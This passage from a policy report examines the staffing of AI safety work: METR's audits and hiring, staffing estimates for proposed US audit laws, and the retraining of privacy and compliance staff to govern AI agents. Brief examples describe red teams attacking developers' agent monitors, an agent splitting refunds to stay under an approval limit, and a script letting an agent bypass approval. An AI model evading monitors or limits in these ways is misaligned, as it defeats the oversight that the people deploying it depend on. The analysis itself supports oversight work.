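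Some of the institute's hires probably added to the pool directly. Of the 15 senior appointments in 2025, six had titles that are common outside AI safety: four in software engineering, one in information security and one in programme management. Some of these people may have worked in AI safety before, but others presumably learned about frontier models on the job. The New York Times also mentions recruits from the intelligence agencies. Xander Davies, who leads a red team (a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses), was 25 in May 2026 and had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His is only one case, but it shows that a person can lead others in this field quite early in a career.

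The institute can hire almost any nationality for technical posts, so some of its growth may have added specialists in Britain without increasing the number worldwide. It supports people it doesn't employ through more than £15 million in research grants and Inspect, its free software for testing models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, and they expect British firms to benefit from workers trained on it.

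Moving an expert into government can be worthwhile even if it doesn't increase the total number of experts. Irving expected to set aside technical safety research when leaving DeepMind, believing that most of it fitted better inside AI companies, but later called this "a bad take". Irving thinks company safety teams pursue too narrow a range of approaches, which leaves a lot for independent researchers to do. The institute's testers can also examine models from several competing companies, which an employee of one company normally can't.

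## METR and the staffing of independent audits

A government that can't hire enough experts can require AI companies to admit independent auditors. Several US legislatures are considering this. METR, the non-profit that studied the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, already does similar work at the companies' invitation. Its hiring therefore gives some idea of how hard it would be to staff compulsory audits.

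### Money without enough people

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

Business Insider visited METR's Berkeley office in July, on the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. A Chinese account of its article, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), puts METR's staff at 35 and its highest advertised salary at $503,000. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, wanted it to be many times larger. She said it could raise the money, but there weren't enough suitable people. Governments, companies and religious groups had asked for METR's help. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage already limited which questions the team could study.

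METR has also raised its pay. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a research job advert from March, offered $285,548 to $503,116 a year. An older advert, apparently from 2024, offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. The bottom of the range rose by 81% and the top by 38%. Arrow and Capron's model predicts rising pay alongside unfilled demand when demand keeps growing. But the newer job may be more senior, and METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, an undated advert, gives a third range of $250,000 to $450,000.

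At the middle of the March range, another 35 researchers would cost about $13.8 million a year in salaries. If METR spent the $71 million on nothing else, it could pay them for about five years, so it could afford to double in size.

METR's shortage of staff depends partly on its hiring standard. Applicants may have to pass a coding test, take-home tasks, several interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. This is a sensible way to choose someone who will look for flaws in a frontier company's monitoring, but it may exclude people who could competently check whether a company follows its own written procedures.

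In September, researchers from Anthropic and Google joined METR. Moves like these increase the number of experts who can act as auditors, but not the total number of experts.

### What METR does now

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). About a sixth of METR's staff, as of August, is therefore working on a single developer.

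METR's other work is also concentrated on a few companies. Its list of updates for 2026 includes eight reviews or tests of one company's models, monitors or risk reports, six of them for Anthropic and two for OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), also by METR, covered Google and Meta as well, and METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. That would leave more than six months between rounds, while the proposed Massachusetts law would require an evaluation about every four months.

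Two of the eight closely resemble containment audits. In one, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. In the other, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, so even a small team can be useful if it has the right skills and access.

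METR is still not an auditor in the legal sense, and the companies choose whether to give it access. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

### What the laws would require

US proposals call the auditors independent verification organisations. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) compared the main proposals in November, and California has since produced another.

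| Measure | What auditors would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Check whether companies keep their own safety promises | Enacted, after passing in July |
| Massachusetts proposal | Audit compliance every year and evaluate catastrophic risk about every four months | Through the Senate but not the House |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Judge whether the largest developers monitor and reduce risks well enough | In the House, and unlikely to pass this Congress |
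| California Assure Act | Work inside major AI companies | Newly proposed |

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois law went further than earlier ones by requiring audits, but Irwin calls the requirement fairly light. A company that promises little can easily pass such an audit. An auditor under the FRONTIER Act would also have to decide whether the promises were good enough, which takes much more technical knowledge.

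The Massachusetts proposal is the most demanding. Auditors would get access to models before release and could question the companies and make recommendations. The proposal is part of a large economic development bill. The House passed its version on 8 July without any rules for frontier AI, and the Senate added them on 24 July (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed by 3 December. If they don't agree by 5 January, the bill dies.

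Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about Massachusetts's proposed AI safety rules, as PYMNTS reported in August in *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation’s Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026). Ryan (2026) described OpenAI's objection in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*.

California's bill would also extend the state's existing rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). A 2024 California bill that would have required audits failed, and New York dropped them from its own bill before the governor signed it. An engineer could therefore reasonably hesitate to train as an AI auditor before a law guarantees the work.

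### How many auditors the work would take

Nobody knows how much work a compulsory audit would involve, so any estimate has to start from assumptions. Suppose there are six developers. Each needs one compliance audit a year, which takes 12 person-months (four people for three months, for example), and three risk evaluations of 18 person-months each. If *n* is the number of developers, *c* the person-months for a compliance audit, *k* the number of evaluations a year and *e* the person-months for each one, then:

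*auditors needed = n × (c + k × e) ÷ 12*

This gives 6 × (12 + 3 × 18) = 396 person-months a year, or 33 people, which is almost METR's whole staff in August.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic suggests the assumptions are at least plausible. Six people working for three months put in 18 person-months. If METR kept a team of six at each of six developers all year, it would need 36 people.

The answer changes a lot with the number of developers and the depth of the work:

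| Change to the example | Person-months a year | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audits only | 72 | 6 |
| One evaluation a year instead of three | 180 | 15 |
| No change | 396 | 33 |
| Compliance audits take twice as long | 468 | 39 |
| Evaluations take twice as long | 720 | 60 |
| Twelve developers | 792 | 66 |
| Twelve developers, and everything takes twice as long | 1,584 | 132 |

Risk evaluations account for 27 of the 33 auditors. A law like Illinois's might therefore need about six auditors, while the Massachusetts proposal might need more than five times as many to cover the same companies.

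Thirty-three auditors are probably too few for a real organisation, since auditors take holidays and have to keep up with new models. If each spends ten months a year on audits, the work takes 40 people. An audit organisation that holds several developers' secrets also needs good security staff. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Adding one manager, lawyer or security specialist for every three of the original 33 auditors brings the total to 44.

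Overlapping laws could greatly increase the number of people needed. If Massachusetts, California and the federal government each required separate audits of the same six developers, the work would take 99 people. Accepting one another's results would keep the number at 33, and lawmakers could agree to that without waiting for more people to be trained.

Reusing tests would also reduce the number of people needed. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If the first developer's evaluation in each round takes 18 person-months, but the other five take only nine each because the team already has the tests, the total falls from 33 people to about 22. This saving depends on the developers' systems being fairly similar, which is more likely when testing a model's abilities than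 when testing a company's internal permissions.

Lawmakers could also require a narrower audit, in which two people spend three weeks attacking a developer's monitors, as METR and Redwood did once at OpenAI. Auditing all six developers this way three times a year would take only about two full-time auditors in total. These audits would leave most catastrophic risks unexamined, but they would test a crucial part of containment.

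### Why developers' own experts can't do the audits

A company's own staff know its systems best, but they have reasons to reach a conclusion their employer will like. Outside assessment can reduce such conflicts of interest, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

Independence matters especially in AI because much of the evidence has to stay secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that companies can't publish many of the details needed to verify their safeguards, and that interpreting those details takes expert judgement. Readers of an audit therefore have to trust the auditor's conclusion, and they have little reason to do so if the auditor owns shares in the company.

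This requirement greatly reduces the number of candidates. The narrow estimate of the containment pool was about 210 people, but 124 of them worked for four AI companies, which leaves 86. The 33 auditors would be 16% of the full pool but 38% of those 86 people, most of whom already have research or evaluation jobs that somebody else would have to take over.

An auditor can recruit from developers, as METR did in September, but the recruits usually have to give up equity. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR goes further and takes no donations from frontier AI companies or their employees. Its president, Chris Painter, says its salaries are close to those at these companies, but it offers no shares. A hypothetical engineer who earns $400,000 in salary and $300,000 in shares each year would lose 43% of total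 pay by moving to METR at the same salary.

A former employee also can't credibly assess their own recent work. With six developers this is manageable, because a former Anthropic employee can examine the other five. Auditors who hope to work for a developer later are a harder problem, because they don't want to offend it. A rule that made them wait a few years before taking such a job would protect their independence, but it would also make auditing a less attractive career.

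Auditors can depend on developers for access as well as money. Developers have given METR access to their models and free use of them, and METR could do little of its work without this. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's assessment of its progress, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. A legal right of access would make auditors less dependent on a company's goodwill.

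Large consulting companies could increase the supply of auditors. Anthropic's evaluators also include Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face. A consulting company can probably find people for compliance work much more easily than METR can. But if it also sells other services to the developer, it has a conflict of interest too.

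### Whether enough people can be found

Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". He thinks very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about how a company governs itself. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, is more hopeful. She called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but said it was not insurmountable with a concerted effort. AVERI is a non-profit that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, founded to promote audits. It helps set standards but does not conduct audits itself, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*.

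These views are compatible, because Frazier describes how many people there are now and Purser how many there could be. They would disagree only about how long the increase would take. Neither is neutral, since Frazier teaches some of the relevant skills and Purser's employer promotes audits.

Splitting up the work makes Purser's view more plausible. Few people have both technical and governance expertise, but an audit team can include a specialist in each. In the staffing example, experienced auditors and lawyers could do most of the compliance work, which takes six of the 33 people. They could probably also handle the interviews and records for the risk evaluations. This would leave fewer than 27 posts that need a scarce machine learning expert.

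Painter thinks more AI company employees might join METR if there were an established system of regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. METR would benefit from such a system, so his optimism deserves some caution. But the argument makes sense, because someone giving up valuable shares will want to know the new job has some authority and will still exist in five years.

A law could also require less audit work at first and add more each year. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are preparing a federal bill that takes this approach. Jacobs told Irwin that, during a transition period, the government would do some of the auditing until there were enough independent organisations.

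In the example with six developers, a law might require one risk evaluation per developer in the first year, two in the second and three in the third. That would take 15 auditors, then 24, then 33, so the field would have to add nine people a year. The UK AI Security Institute has added about 37 technical staff a year, so adding nine is a modest target for employers that can pay well. If the law covered 12 developers and required twice the depth, the same schedule would take 60 auditors in the first year and 36 more in each of the next two, and hiring them would be much harder.

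Government help would matter most at the beginning. At the British institute's level of spending, the US government's AI testing centre could support about 11 technical staff. That would cover most of the 15 auditors needed in the first year, but the centre already has other work and would need more money to take on audits. It would also have to avoid recruiting from METR.

### The assessors for US defence contractors

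The US Defense Department has already had to create a large group of outside assessors. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires many contractors to have an approved private company check their security before they handle certain sensitive information.

The department published the first version in January 2020. In an interim rule that year, it expected 1,500 contractors to need certification in the first year and 7,500 in the second, but the programme didn't keep to that schedule. In November 2021 the department announced a redesign that let contractors with less sensitive information assess themselves. Formal certification did not begin until January 2025.

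The final rule, published in October 2024, expected about 221,000 contractors and subcontractors to fall under the programme, of which 76,598 would need certification from an outside company. It spread these over seven years:

| Year of the programme | Outside certifications expected | Full-time assessors at one person-month each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 517 | 43 |
| 2 | 2,599 | 217 |
| 3 | 8,666 | 722 |
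| 4 | 16,205 | 1,350 |

The certifications are the department's forecasts, and the person-month is only an assumption to show the scale. On these figures, the plan would need about 31 times as many assessors in the fourth year as in the first. Going from 15 AI auditors to 33 in two years looks easy by comparison.

But defence assessors come from a much larger profession. An assessor needs at least three years of experience in cybersecurity and one in auditing or assessment, so the programme mostly gives existing professionals a new qualification. The 1,350 assessors would be about one in 4,000 of the world's cybersecurity workers, though a larger share of those who could easily do the job, since many live abroad. The 33 AI auditors would be about one in six of the people in the narrow containment pool.

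Defence assessors also work from a fixed list. Most outside certifications check the same 110 security requirements, so a course can teach people what to look for. AI auditors have no comparable list. The Center for Democracy and Technology considers it notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what they should, and finds little agreement about what the main risks are. Compliance audits come closest to the defence model, because the auditor can compare what a company does with what it has promised.

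The defence rules on independence are also easier to satisfy. Assessors may not certify a contractor that they helped to prepare within the previous three years. There are tens of thousands of contractors, so an assessor who has advised ten can still certify nearly all the others. Under a similar rule, an AI expert who had advised three of six developers could audit only the other three.

The defence programme supports the case for phasing audits in, but it is a poor guide to how quickly AI auditors could become available. It took five years to reach formal certification, even with a large profession to recruit from, and much of that time went on redesigning the programme and writing its rules. In November 2026, Irwin still described the department as setting the system up. Legislators could avoid some of this delay for AI audits by deciding what auditors must check well before the first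 audits are due. This would also show people considering the job what they need to learn.

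## Corporate AI governance teams: retraining privacy, security and compliance staff

Even the strictest of the proposed audit laws would cover only a few AI developers. The many other companies that use AI agents have to govern them with their own staff, and they usually start with existing employees such as privacy lawyers, compliance officers and security managers. There are far more of these people than AI safety researchers, and a basic course takes only days. But the courses mostly teach them to set rules, and containment also needs someone who can make software enforce them.

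### What companies told IAPP

IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* draws on a survey of 671 people in 45 countries and territories, conducted in spring 2024, when few companies used agents. IAPP is an association of privacy professionals that sells training and certificates. It published the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so both gain if companies believe they need more AI governance. Most respondents probably worked in privacy or a related job, and about two-thirds of their organisations had headquarters in North America.

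Of these organisations, 77% were working on AI governance, as were close to 90% of those that already used AI. That work could be minimal. IAPP observed that companies often have a written policy but no dedicated employees until AI becomes central to their strategy.

The share of respondents who had difficulty finding qualified AI professionals was 23.5% according to the report's text and 31% according to its chart. More respondents (49%) named a poor understanding of AI within the organisation, a problem companies can reduce by training the staff they have.

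Only 10 of the 671 respondents (1.5%) expected to need no additional people for AI governance over the next year, yet only 8% said their organisation was recruiting a specialist in it. The difference may be because organisations were drawing these people from other departments, as IAPP suggests. Like ISC2's workforce gap, the need that respondents reported is not a measure of vacancies. Most respondents (64%) also called their AI governance budget insufficient. The share recruiting rose from 6% of organisations with budgets under $100,000 to 38% of those with more than $5 million, though the percentages suggest that the group with the largest budgets had only about 13 respondents.

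There doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition. Instead, IAPP published *AI Governance Skills Framework* on 30 September 2026. In it, Casovan uses IAPP's surveys and job adverts from January to July to sort AI governance jobs into eight types of work: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Casovan found that many of the jobs overlapped, and expects the market to need more time before each job can be matched to a standard of training.

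### How IBM built its team

Companies in the survey typically gave AI governance to existing staff first and later hired managers, often from privacy or another field that deals with digital rules. IBM's Chief Privacy Office, for example, already assessed how projects used personal data and managed compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. IBM made the office responsible for AI as well and eventually renamed it the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology.

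The office extended its existing assessment software to cover AI, so its staff could keep working in a familiar way. Lawyers studied current and upcoming laws to decide which questions the new assessments should include. IBM formed a core team of project managers and specialists in software development, law and compliance. It also placed compliance specialists in its business units to help assess new AI systems. IBM expects to need more people who can attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, a skill that privacy work doesn't teach.

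IBM had unusual advantages, including more than a decade of work on AI and a privacy office with its own software. A company with neither would presumably take longer to build a similar team, even if its staff learned as quickly.

Privacy departments led AI governance at 22% of the organisations in the survey, legal and compliance departments at another 22%, and IT at 17%. Security, the department closest to containment, led at only 5%, although 53% of respondents expected it to become more involved. IAPP thinks privacy or ethics departments are the better choice to lead, because 67% of respondents were confident of complying with the EU's AI Act where privacy led, compared with 36% where IT did. This is weak evidence, because privacy lawyers are likely to feel confident about a law whether or not they know what their company's agents can access.

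### What a 30-hour certificate covers

IAPP's AI Governance Professional certificate (AIGP) is one indication of how short the retraining can be. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study, less than a working week. IAPP also offers two-day classes. The three-hour exam consists of 100 multiple-choice questions. One sample question asks for the main purpose of an AI impact assessment.

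The syllabus covers laws, standards and how to govern AI during development and use, including monitoring after release. Its outline doesn't mention sandboxes or agents' permissions. IAPP describes the training as "baseline knowledge". By comparison, engineers at AWS who already understood the software they were describing needed two to three weeks to get useful results from a single formal method.

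IAPP doesn't seem to publish the number of people who hold the AIGP. When it launched the certificate, IAPP said more than 4,000 people had signed up for the training, but some may never have taken the exam. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports fewer than 4,000 holders and attributes the figure to IAPP, but this secondhand report is too indirect to rely on.

White reports in *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification* that the total for all IAPP certificates has passed 100,000. That total is little help, because most of the certificates IAPP offers are in privacy and one person can hold several (Tobey holds at least five).

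ISACA, a professional association that trains and certifies IT auditors, already offers AI certificates in audit, security management and risk. It plans to add one in governance in early 2027 (Maundrill, 2026, *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*). In ISACA's 2025 poll of more than 3,000 professionals, 32% said their organisation gave no employees any AI training. Many companies therefore have yet to do the easiest part of retraining.

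### How fast the GDPR created a profession

The GDPR is the best available example of a law that created a large number of similar jobs. It requires public authorities and many companies to appoint a data protection officer with expert knowledge of data protection law and practice. The European Parliament approved it in 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. Before that, only Germany had such a requirement.

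IAPP first estimated that Europe would need at least 28,000 data protection officers, and later forecast up to 75,000 posts worldwide. By May 2019, about 500,000 European organisations had registered one, according to IAPP (2019). The number was this high partly because many organisations appointed officers without having to. *Only nine percent of Privacy Pros Report Full Compliance with GDPR* found that nearly three-quarters of organisations subject to GDPR had an officer, including some that were not legally required to have one.

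There were far fewer officers than organisations, because one person can serve several. Seers' *The Rise Of Data Protection Officers*, a blog post from a company that sells privacy services, cites about 52,000 French organisations sharing some 18,000 officers. If the ratio was the same across Europe, the 500,000 organisations had about 173,000 officers. That is still six times the first estimate, but some of these officers, particularly in Germany, had done the job before the law required it.

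Competence is much harder to measure than the number of officers, but the available signs suggest that it grew more slowly. IAPP says its certificates of all kinds doubled to 25,000 in roughly two years from 2016, and its European certificate tripled. Even if each of the 25,000 had belonged to a different European officer, about six in seven officers would have had no IAPP certificate. Certificates are only a rough indication of competence, though, because many officers without one were surely capable lawyers.

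In 2019, only 9% of privacy professionals reported that their organisation fully complied with the GDPR. Full compliance is a demanding standard that depends on budgets and old computer systems as well as on the data protection officer. But appointing an officer evidently didn't solve the problem quickly. IAPP recalls that organisations were still catching up long after the law took effect.

The picture was better by January 2024, when the European Data Protection Board published the results of an investigation by 25 national authorities. A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024) reports that most data protection officers said they had the necessary skills and received training. These are self-assessments, but they are consistent with people learning the job after they get it.

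If a law required every company to appoint an AI containment officer, companies could probably fill most of the posts within two years. They would do it as they did under the GDPR, by giving existing employees a new title and sharing outside specialists. But learning on the job would be riskier for containment officers than for data protection officers, who can often correct a poor policy later. An agent can exploit a gap in its permissions before anyone notices it.

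### New posts in security and smaller teams in privacy

In the 2026 SANS survey, 95% of organisations said regulatory directives affected their security hiring, but the rules they named most often are not about AI. According to Intelligent CISO, 30% named NIS2, an EU law on the security of essential services, 29% named the US defence certification programme, and 26% named DORA, which covers EU financial companies. The survey is therefore evidence that rules can affect hiring budgets, but not that AI laws have produced many containment jobs.

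The same survey found that companies are nevertheless creating AI posts. Among organisations that had added roles, 34% had filled posts for AI security specialists, 32% for AI security engineers and 30% for AI governance analysts. These percentages don't show how many of the people were new to the work, because a company can fill an "AI security engineer" post by retitling an engineer it already has.

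Intelligent CISO reports that 54% of organisations in the SANS survey had AI governance policies, but only 38% gave staff comprehensive AI security training. Some companies therefore have rules for what agents may do but have not fully trained staff to check that agents follow them.

Privacy departments have fewer people to spare than they did. ISACA surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* report and found that the median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Different people may have answered each year, so the real fall could be smaller. Half the respondents expected their budget to shrink in the next 12 months, and 22% expected it to grow.

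A team of five that gives one person to AI governance loses a fifth of its staff, compared with an eighth for a team of eight. The people with the most useful background are also the hardest to spare. Technical expertise was the most common skills gap in privacy teams, and 47% of respondents said they had too few technical privacy staff. To fill the gap, respondents most often recommended retraining people from outside privacy, so privacy teams are looking for people to retrain while AI governance teams recruit from them.

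Pay gives privacy staff a reason to move. Kanthasamy and Jones (2025), in *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, surveyed more than 1,600 people and found these medians:

| Field of work | Median salary |
|---|---|
| Privacy only | $123,000 |
| AI governance only | $151,800 |
| Both | $169,700 |
| Technical AI governance in the technology sector | $221,000 |

People who worked only in AI governance earned 23% more than those who worked only in privacy, though they may also have been more senior or lived in richer countries. Privacy staff numbers may have fallen partly because people moved into AI governance. If so, some of the staff who could make that move already have, and fewer candidates are left.

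### What retrained staff can and can't do

Much of AI governance resembles work that privacy and compliance staff already do. Houlihan's *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice* calls for each use of AI to have a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence to support its approval. A privacy officer who has kept a list of every system that uses personal data can keep a similar list of agents and what they can access. Compliance staff know how to write a policy that people can follow and record who agreed to an exception.

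They can also set approval rules. Suppose a shop's refund agent handles 2,000 refunds a day, and a person needs three minutes to check one. If the shop requires approval above $200, and 5% of refunds exceed that, checking those 100 takes five hours. If it lowers the limit to $50, and 40% exceed that, checking those 800 takes 40 hours, a day's work for nearly six people. Someone with no knowledge of machine learning can do this calculation and ask the shop's managers how much risk they will accept to save five salaries.

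Existing staff may even spot weaknesses that an engineer would miss. For example, the agent could get round a $200 limit by splitting a $600 refund into four of $150. Anyone who has worked on preventing money laundering will recognise this, because criminals split deposits to stay below reporting limits. The obvious remedy is to apply the limit to each customer's total, but someone who understands the payment software has to check that it adds up the refunds correctly and that the agent has no other way to send money.

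Designing that control, or the sandbox around the agent, is engineering work. None of the IAPP, SANS or ISACA surveys tested whether retrained staff could do this work or measure a monitor's errors. A short course can teach a compliance officer to ask how many false alarms a monitor raises and what cases its makers tested it on. Building those test cases takes experience in evaluating models.

How much retraining achieves therefore depends heavily on a person's previous job. A security engineer who spends 30 hours learning about agents may soon be able to restrict an agent's permissions, because they already had most of the necessary knowledge. A privacy lawyer who takes the same course will probably be ready to write the agent's rules, but far from ready to build its sandbox.

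IAPP expects demand for hundreds of thousands of AI governance professionals, though it sells the training and so benefits from a high estimate. It considers existing staff only part of the answer, which is probably right, but retrained staff can ease the shortage of designers without designing anything themselves. If a designer spends 30% of the week on inventories, policies and approval records, handing all of this to governance staff leaves time for 43% more design work (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). The real gain would be smaller, since the designer still has to explain the system to them, but even half of it would be close to a year's growth in technical AI safety staff (26% in the central estimate).

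### Buying containment instead of designing it

A company can also need fewer designers because it buys a sandbox, monitor or permission system from a vendor. The vendor designs the product once, and each customer only has to fit it to its own software. The saving depends on the number of customers and on how much fitting each one needs. If *n* is the number of companies, *d* the person-months of design work each would need every year on its own, *v* the number of designers at vendors, and *c* the person-months of fitting per company each year, then:

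*designers needed without vendors = n × d ÷ 12*

*designers needed with vendors = v + n × c ÷ 12*

Suppose 1,000 companies would each need six person-months a year, and three vendors with 40 designers each could supply all of them:

| | Designers at vendors | Designers needed by customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company designs its own containment | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Fitting takes half a month per company | 120 | 42 | 162 |
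| Fitting takes three months per company | 120 | 250 | 370 |

The same companies need about a third as many designers if fitting is easy, and about three-quarters as many if it is difficult. If fitting takes half a month, vendors reduce the number of designers needed only once they have more than about 260 customers in total.

The sandbox and the log are likely to be the easiest parts to fit to a company, because they work in much the same way everywhere. Permissions and transition rules are harder. For example, a vendor won't know about an old maintenance script that lets a coding agent bypass the approval step, so someone at the company has to find it. A monitor is in between, because the vendor can build it once, but each customer has to check its error rates on its own agents' actions.

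Boston Consulting Group's experience suggests that ready-made products don't always fit. IAPP reports that the company compared commercial tools for managing AI risk, found none that met its needs and built its own. The investment was worthwhile because the company uses the tool on all its internal and client projects. This is limited evidence about containment, because the tool records risks and safeguards rather than containing agents, and commercial products have probably improved since.

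Buying also concentrates designers at vendors, which employ 74% of them in the example with easy fitting. This could help with training, since a beginner in a team of 40 has far more people to learn from than a company's only designer. But customers may be left with nobody who can tell a good product from a bad one. *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026), a study by Vanta, which sells compliance software, found that 92% of leaders said they trusted their AI vendors, and that there was only one governance post for every seven posts that involved building AI.

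A shared product also means that a single gap can expose every company at once. If 1,000 companies each design their own containment, and each design has a 2% chance of a serious gap, about 20 companies will have one, and the number will hardly ever exceed 35. If they all use one product with a 0.5% chance of a serious gap, the average falls to five, but there is a 1 in 200 chance that all 1,000 are exposed together. Each company is safer with the shared product, but a government might still prefer several competing products, or more demanding tests of the most popular one. Testing three products thoroughly would take far fewer auditors than testing 1,000 separate designs, although someone would still have to check how each company had set them up.
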